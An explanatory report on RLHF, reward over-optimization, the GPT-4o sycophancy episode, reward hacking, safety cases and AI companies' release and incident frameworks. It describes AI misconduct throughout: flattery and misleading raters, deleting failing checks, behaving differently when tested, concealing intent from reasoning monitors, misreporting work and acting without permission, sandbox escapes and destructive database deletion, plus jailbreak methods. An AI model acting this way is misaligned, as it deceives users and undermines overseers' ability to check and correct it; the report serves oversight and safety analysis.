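- π is the model in training, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that it gives answer *y* to prompt *x*.
- π₀ is the starting model, which has learned from the example answers.
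- E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] is the average reward for the answers that π gives to the training prompts.
- KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from π₀. It is the average of ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) over π's answers, and it is zero if the two models behave identically.
- β is the penalty weight. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answers. If training moves the language model toward very different ones, such as strings of flattering nonsense, the rewards may no longer match what people would choose.

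### Why some harmful answers remain

Under ideal training, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β), so the answer's original probability is adjusted up or down according to its reward.

Suppose the starting model answers a certain kind of request harmfully 10% of the time and safely the rest. The reward model scores the harmful answer 2 points below the safe one, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e^(−2/0.5), or about 0.018. The odds fall from 1 in 9 to about 0.002, so the model now gives the harmful answer about 0.2% of the time, which is still about 2,000 times in a million such requests.

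Training does not remove the last 0.2% because eliminating those answers would raise the average reward by about 0.004 but increase the penalty by about 0.005.

The company could choose a lower β, but this would also increase the effect of any mistake in the reward model. The next table adds a flattering answer that also starts at 10%. The reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above an honest answer.

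| Penalty weight β | Harmful answer, correctly scored 2 points lower | Flattering answer, wrongly scored 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 0.004% | 86% |

Real training rarely reaches this optimum, so the figures illustrate the trade-off and do not predict any model's behavior. Even at the optimum, any answer that was possible at the start remains possible. An attacker may also find a wording that raises the starting odds of the harmful answer. If the starting model would give that answer 99% of the time, the same rewards with β at 0.5 would reduce that rate only to about 64%.

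RLHF changes how likely a model is to give an answer, but doesn't remove its ability to give it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that this change is easy to reverse. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it then complied with many harmful requests it had previously refused. In their literature review, Popchanovska and colleagues cite researchers who argue that RLHF may hide problem behavior and so create a "false sense of safety".

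### From simulated robots to chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. With about 900 of these choices, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a movement that is hard to describe in a formula.

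Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs for the reward model to learn from. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

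InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks that required it to use only the text supplied (21% of the time, compared with 41%). When the instructions asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. But it showed no significant improvement in tests of social bias, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT, which was better at following instructions, wrote more toxic answers than GPT-3.

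In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two aims conflict because a model can avoid nearly all harm by refusing to help. Larger models balanced the two aims better. Training also improved the larger models' results on most standard language tests, while smaller models lost some ability.

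### Inconsistent and biased ratings

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) groups RLHF's failures by whether they start in the human feedback, the reward model, or the training of the final model. It also separates problems that better technique could solve from fundamental ones, for which companies need measures other than RLHF. One fundamental problem is that people cannot reliably judge answers to very difficult questions.

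Raters disagree even on easier questions. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

Random rating mistakes shrink the reward gap between safe and harmful answers. If 95% of careful raters would choose a safe answer over a harmful one, the gap is about 2.9. If tired raters click the opposite of the answer they prefer in 20% of comparisons, the safe answer wins only 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), and the gap falls to about 1.2. With β at 0.5, a harmful answer that started at 10% would end at about 1% instead of 0.03%. More ratings of the same quality would only measure the smaller gap more precisely, so the company would have to improve the ratings or correct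 for the errors.

Training can also turn a modest majority into near-uniform behavior. If 60% of raters prefer one answer to a political question, 40% prefer another, and the starting model gives each half the time, then with β at 0.1 the trained model would give the majority's answer 98% of the time, even though no rater made a mistake. Casper and colleagues consider this another fundamental problem, since a single reward model cannot represent a society whose members want different things.

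More worryingly, models can learn to make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks. The models had not become much better at the tasks. A company that relied on human approval would have seen an improvement, even though wrong answers had become harder for users to catch.

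### Over-optimizing the reward model

Even with good ratings, the reward model only approximates what people want. OpenAI described an early example in 2017, when it trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to grasp the object, and the human raters approved.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this kind of error grows. Collecting new human ratings at every stage would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then trained language models to score well on the imitations. The language models' scores from the imitations kept rising, but their scores from the original reward model rose at first and then fell.

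With reinforcement learning, the true score roughly followed *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. If, for illustration, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the true score peaks at about 1.4 when *d* is 2.7 and falls to zero when *d* is 7.4. Someone who saw only the reward model's score would not know to stop at the peak.

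Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and did not improve the true score a model could reach at a given distance from its starting point. A company therefore has to keep checking the model against new human judgments during training, preferably from people who did not help train the reward model.

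### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than tell them the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five leading AI assistants and traced it partly to human preferences. In Anthropic's comparison data, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

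The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

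OpenAI had combined several changes to make better use of user feedback, memory (information ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

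An example with invented numbers shows how adding a useful signal could do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. OpenAI did not publish the real weights and presented its explanation as preliminary, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

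The update went through several checks before release:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behavior | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Did not measure sycophancy in enough detail |
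| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Did not explicitly cover sycophancy |

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but in hands-on tests of an update to the model, some experts were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these subjective impressions, despite good results on other tests. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

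The trial was also less independent than it seemed, because OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such trials and had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably do well. The experts' impressions were vaguer, but the experts knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and were not simply recording whether they liked an answer.

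OpenAI completed the release on Friday and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterward, OpenAI said it would add tests of sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliable behavior as reasons to block a release. It promised to do this even when user trials looked good and the evidence of a problem came from impressions. OpenAI had concluded that it "focused too much on short-term feedback," so it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It also planned to let some users try updates early and to describe known limitations even for small updates.

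The promise to let experts' impressions block a release addresses the mistake most directly. More tests would catch sycophancy next time but might miss another unexpected change in behavior. However, the promise only works if someone is willing to delay a popular update because a few experts are uneasy, and that willingness is hard for outsiders to verify.

### Good behavior that does not carry over

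Casper and colleagues point out that a model can behave badly after release even if every reward during training was correct. The rewards cover only the situations in the training data. If a model had permission to complete every training task, for instance, it would earn the same rewards whether it learned to respect permission or to finish every task. The difference would appear only when it met a task it did not have permission to complete.

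In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Fewer than 1% of the requests worked in English, but 79% worked for an attacker who could try several of these languages. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models did well in languages that have far more text to learn from.

Safety training on conversations may also fail to carry over to tasks where a model takes actions. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) report in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* that models that refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when they controlled a web browser. When people reworded the requests, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks.

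Developers have since trained models specifically to work as agents, but similar problems continue. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

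Further training can also make behavior worse. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had scored worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, or how well a model behaves as people intend. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest about what it had and had not done, and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use it in later versions. This case is more encouraging than GPT-4o's because the company found the problem before release and acted on it.

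### AI feedback and written principles

Human ratings are slow to collect, and raters cannot check everything that recent models produce, so companies also use ratings from other models. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic introduced one approach, which used a short list of written principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer.

In the method's first stage, a model answered a harmful request, criticized its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness. Anthropic still used human ratings for helpfulness. The resulting model was less harmful than earlier ones at a similar level of helpfulness, and it more often explained its objections instead of just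 refusing.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, compared training a model with AI feedback to training it with human feedback. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time after AI feedback and 73% of the time after human feedback. In conversations designed to test harmlessness, raters judged 88% of the answers harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback.

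AI feedback does not prevent over-optimization. When Anthropic trained a model for too long with its principles, the model began adding stock phrases to its answers, for example telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". AI raters also share the weaknesses of the automated graders that companies use in evaluations. If the same model supplies the training feedback and grades the final tests, its mistakes will affect both, and the tests will not reveal them.

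Written principles also let people read them and object. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution state how each company wants its models to behave, whereas thousands of individual ratings may contain a bias that nobody chose. But a model may not follow a written rule. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Some newer models also learn to reason about the rules before they answer. With ordinary RLHF, a model has to infer the rules from many labeled examples, which makes unfamiliar cases harder to handle. OpenAI's deliberative alignment instead teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to work out which ones apply. For a question about household chemicals, the model might first recall that it is allowed to explain which products are dangerous to mix but not to help someone make a weapon.

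A model's reasoning can help people understand why it refused or complied, and it gives the model more time to recognize a disguised request. But the model may still recall a rule and not follow it. A model that reasons well could also find exceptions to the rule, so companies still have to test its actions.

### OpenAI's guidance on reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning well beyond conversation, including to train agents on tasks such as programming, where software often supplies the reward by checking the result. This avoids some human errors but creates new opportunities for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. If a coding agent deletes a failing check and the grader counts the task as complete, training makes the agent more likely to delete checks again.

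In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its training systems and monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the training is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation.

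Developers should avoid rewarding reward hacks, according to the guidance reported by The Indian Express. AI agents and human reviewers should search the training tasks for flaws, and developers should adjust the graders to penalize models that exploit them. Even a small share of faulty tasks matters. In a run with a million attempts, a flaw in 1% of them would give the model 10,000 chances to be rewarded for cheating.

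Developers should also track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set levels of test recognition that would halt further development. Otherwise, a model could learn to behave well only when it detects a test, and its improving scores would make the training look successful.

Another rule, from OpenAI, is that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, during training. Monitoring software can search this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If a grader penalized a model for writing "I will delete the failing check", the model might stop deleting checks, or it might keep deleting them without writing about it, and the company would lose its warning.

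Companies have broken this rule by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders could see the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during some of the training, and Anthropic had made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Because a written policy doesn't prevent accidents like these, developers should also use automatic checks of what information each grader receives.

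*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary of the guidance by 卜, explains that someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety documentation's argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the training pauses automatically. After a serious incident, researchers must look for the cause, for example by removing parts of the training and checking whether the behavior disappears.

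These rules would have helped with some of the problems in the GPT-4o case. A dissenting report could have forced OpenAI to answer the experts' concerns in writing, and a veto could have delayed the release. But the guidance covers only reinforcement learning, not decisions about internal use or public release. OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into practice when it published the guidance, according to 卜.

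Mowshowitz thought full implementation would greatly improve on current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted more people to have a veto, including board members and technical staff. He also wanted OpenAI to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would help with training, because a blocked attempt reveals as much about what the model has learned as a successful one.

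By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company still did not fully rely on that behavior to prevent harm. During research, it kept its frontier models off the live internet and restricted what they could access, in case the training had not worked as intended.

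## Deciding whether the remaining risk allows release

Training on human feedback makes harmful answers rarer but does not rule them out, so a company has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. It compares the test results with its thresholds, adds filters, access limits and security, and estimates the risk that remains with everything in place. It then writes down the argument for release, and someone with the authority to block the release approves or rejects it.

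### What several safeguards achieve together

Suppose a company's new chatbot scores above the pass mark on a hacking test, and the company treats it as having crossed a capability threshold. The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters requests and answers, and verifies customers' identities before giving them advanced hacking help. Each safeguard, tested alone, misses 10% of harmful requests.

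If each of the three safeguards misses 10% of harmful requests and they fail independently, 0.1% get through (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10). But if 2% of harmful requests use a trick that defeats all three, about 2% get through, roughly twenty times as many. The next table uses invented figures to show how this changes the residual risk.

| | Independent failures | 2% of requests defeat all three |
|---|---|---|
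| Harmful requests that get a working answer | 0.1% | About 2% |
| Working answers, from 100,000 requests a year | 100 | About 2,000 |
| Successful attacks, if 1 in 1,000 working answers leads to one | 0.1 | About 2 |
| Expected yearly loss, at $2 million per attack | $200,000 | About $4 million |

If the company's limit is an expected loss of $1 million a year, it can release the chatbot in the first case but not in the second. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same 10% in both cases, so the company has to attack all three together to find out which case applies.

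Adding a fourth safeguard might barely help, because if the same trick defeated it too, about 2% of requests would still get through. A safeguard that stopped half of the requests using the trick would cut the total to about 1%, even if it stopped no others.

Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without filters or identity checks and train it to stop refusing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore recommends a security level, based on a scale from RAND, for each critical capability. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends RAND's level 2 plus extra measures against dishonest staff and well-funded non-state groups.

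Training and monitoring can also fail together, if a model still cheats after training but leaves its intention out of its written reasoning.

Anthropic has tried to improve its attacks on the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding ways around these filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic compared an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. A failed attack is more reassuring when the attacker is stronger, but Anthropic carried out the comparison itself.

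### Writing a safety case

A safety case for release makes a claim about a system's safety in a stated setting and backs it with evidence. In the chatbot example, the $1 million limit allows 500 working answers a year, or 0.5% of 100,000 requests. A short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When people use the chatbot through the company's own service, no more than 0.5% of harmful hacking requests get a working answer |
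| Evidence | Red-teamers attacked all the safeguards together 1,000 times without success, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% |
| Assumption | Criminals will use methods similar to the red-teamers' and send no more than 100,000 requests a year |
| Condition that would defeat the claim | Someone publishes a method that gets past all three safeguards |

A reviewer can now question each part. For example, the red-teamers may have been less skilled than real criminals. The expected loss also depends on the number of requests. If criminals sent 500,000 requests and 0.3% succeeded, the claim would still be true, but the expected loss from the 1,500 working answers would be $3 million. The company would have to monitor the number of requests after release as well as the success rate.

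OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Google requires a safety case when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, and may revise the safety case based on what happens after release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 contains a much longer argument. Its case on misalignment has eight main claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The experiments and the training review support only the weaker conclusion "somewhat unlikely".

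Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a model has hidden misalignment. If three independent pieces of evidence each divide the odds by three, the chance falls to about 0.9%. But if all three come from tests that the model recognizes in the same way, together they may provide no more evidence than one of them would, and the chance falls only to about 7.7%.

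The argument's structure also helps readers see what happens if a claim is wrong. Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its other protections would prevent a catastrophe from undetected, pervasive misalignment, so its case depends heavily on the claim that no such misalignment exists. Readers would find it hard to notice this dependence in a list of test results. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment and includes that review. Claude may find mistakes, but its approval is weak evidence because a misaligned model could approve the assessment too.

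### How the three companies decide

All three companies have published rules for these decisions, and they revise them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 by July. Version 3.1 of Google's rules dates from April 2026. OpenAI has promised to rewrite its *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by the end of November, so the latest public version appears to be the one from April 2025.

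| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
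| Required safeguards | Sufficient safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | The company's own planned safeguards; it recommends stronger ones for the whole industry but does not promise them | Safeguards that bring residual risk to an acceptable level, supported by a safety case at critical levels |
| Who decides | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
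| Who can overrule | The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions | Nobody named |

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee gained the power to delay releases when OpenAI made it an independent board committee, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. This is the clearest power to overrule management in any of the three frameworks, but its value depends on whether the committee hears about problems in time. In its November account, OpenAI says only that the advisory group "may" review the company's decisions.

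At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. They share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees receive the full report. These measures make it harder to hide a bad decision, but the policy doesn't give the board or the trust a routine veto.

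The exception is when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Both the board and the trust must then approve the decision. Anthropic also says it will admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. Google may consider whether rivals' models are equally capable and less well protected, but its framework describes no extra approval for decisions that rely on this.

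The companies also differ on internal use. Before Google externally releases a model that could help people carry out cyberattacks, it has to show that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. It doesn't have to show this before using the model internally or developing it further, because it argues that background checks and limits on access are enough to deal with misuse by staff. Google does require a review before high-risk internal use of models that reach its levels for AI research and misalignment. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development for all its tracked categories, including cyberattacks.

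None of the frameworks turns the final judgment into a calculation like the one for the chatbot. OpenAI asks for "sufficient" safeguards, Anthropic recommends a "strong argument", and Google wants an "acceptable" level of risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objects that OpenAI generally doesn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work. This makes the framework less of a commitment, since OpenAI could accept weak evidence and still follow its rules.

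Deciding whether a threshold has been met can also require a lot of judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

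In July 2026 Anthropic added that this second condition would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress had slowed. It reasoned that the existing trend might then continue. That is a sensible reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means Anthropic could come to depend heavily on AI models for research without crossing the threshold, as long as the models could not replace all its staff.

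### Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's original 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had pledged to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 ended this unconditional pledge.

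Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. It also says it can no longer specify in detail, years ahead, which tests and safeguards future models will need. It is more honest to change a promise before a crisis than to leave it in place and break it later.

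Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that meets its threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

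Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is when competition is most likely to weaken safety. If every company used Anthropic's reasoning, none would be the first to pause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, listed the change among his complaints about the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of decisions that had been costly to the company, including delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agreed that they were costly but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

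Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic might also pause when neither promise applied. In November 2026, it postponed the main training of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same announcement as a pause in general releases, which would be a different measure from delaying training.

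The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it can act cautiously without a binding pledge. It also weakens the argument that a company can't slow down unless its rivals do too. Amodei said that leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. Anthropic could therefore have kept a limited promise, such as a six-week pause whenever it could not make a strong case for safety, whatever its rivals did. The current policy includes no such promise and lets Anthropic decide when to pause and for how long.

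### Three decisions in 2026

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability and released it in September 2026 with limits on its use for hacking. Before the release, OpenAI had promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to test this capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's published evidence included the expert-led attacks and the refusal test, in which 8.5% of requests got past the model's training.

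The decision therefore depended on the remaining safeguards, and on whether the same tricks worked against them. Ordinary users could test the finished product but not each safeguard separately, so they could not find out how often the safeguards failed together. OpenAI's framework also gave them no maximum failure rate to compare with the results. Some secrecy was reasonable, because publishing details of unfixed software flaws would help attackers.

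OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra later that month because of its behavior, although it hadn't said that the model had crossed a new capability threshold. According to ABC Color's *OpenAI no lanzará su nuevo modelo de IA por problemas de seguridad* (2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this could be unsafe. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its permissions without making it give up whenever it met an obstacle. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

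In press reports, Jain described the kinds of failure but gave no test scores. Outsiders could not tell how much worse the model was or whether OpenAI had set a limit in advance. Missing evidence is less worrying when a company withholds a model than when it releases one, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults. But without a stated limit, outsiders cannot predict whether OpenAI would withhold another model with the same results.

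Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September with a "low" rating for misalignment risk. Its tests gave mixed evidence for that rating. The model rarely escaped from a weakened sandbox, but in about a third of behavior tests, recognizing that it was being tested affected its choices. The rating also depended on how much of Anthropic's earlier reasoning still applied. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model, and the August report focused on Mythos 5 and another model called Model 2.

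Outsiders could not repeat the measurements of the model's internal activity, which require access to the weights. They also had no number for "low" risk, which could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another. Mowshowitz reported in October that METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. METR's agreement gives that conclusion some support because METR is a separate organization, but the support would be stronger if METR had also accepted the method.

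Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a report only if the model it covers meets the automated research threshold and the report omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusion. Anthropic has since said that it met this threshold, so future reports with major omissions should get such a review. The reviewers will see almost everything and may publish their disagreements, but the policy does not let them block a release.

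### Reviews before and after release

A decision about public release comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. In the account it published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds details about internal use.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
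|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | The wider internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Good behavior learned in training, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| Public use | Customers' computers and data, for example through the coding agent Codex | Good behavior and system-level controls, with monitoring |

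To get help with real work, employees have to give a model access to more systems. That access makes the model harder to contain, so the main protections change and the model's behavior matters more. A review that accepted a model for research therefore would not justify giving it access to staff messages.

OpenAI also tests the isolation itself by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape from their environment or contact agents that they should be unable to reach. This is more realistic than a checklist of security settings. However, a model could find an escape route and conceal it, so OpenAI also needs human testers and records of what the models tried. Because of the July breach of Hugging Face, the company had already decided not to rely on isolation alone, and it now monitors all internal use of models with tools.

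*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the system OpenAI uses to enforce the approval of safety cases on its research computers. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each time the job needs output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room stops working, the software refuses every request, so the research stops rather than continuing without the check.

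After someone decides to stop a job, the model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds. If 1,000 agents each took one action every five seconds, they could take 7,000 more actions in that time. The safety case for such a job would have to show that isolation could contain those actions, or that the company could reverse them.

Amodei proposed rules in November that would let regulators block training and internal use, as well as commercial release, if the risk was unacceptable. Under the three companies' own frameworks, only people within each company's governance structure can do this.

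## Responding to incidents and reporting them

When a company decides to test or release a model, it relies on assumptions that may be wrong, for example about how well it has isolated the model. A good response to an incident limits the harm and then corrects the mistaken assumption. The company may also have to report the incident to the authorities, although California said the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not meet its threshold for mandatory reporting.

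### From a complaint to a new safeguard

Suppose a customer complains that an AI coding agent deleted a database it had no permission to touch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarizes the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which shows how a developer could handle the complaint.

A company first has to detect an incident. OpenAI looks for possible incidents through automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, notices from regulators and the press, and reviews of activity on and off its services. A complaint comes late because the harm, such as the loss of a database, has already happened.

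Staff then triage the event by deciding whether it is an AI safety incident, rating its severity and notifying the right teams. The first report may describe only part of the harm, so the rating should rise if the logs show that the agent also deleted databases belonging to 40 other customers. It should also rise if the agent deleted only one worthless file but could have deleted a hospital's records with the same permissions.

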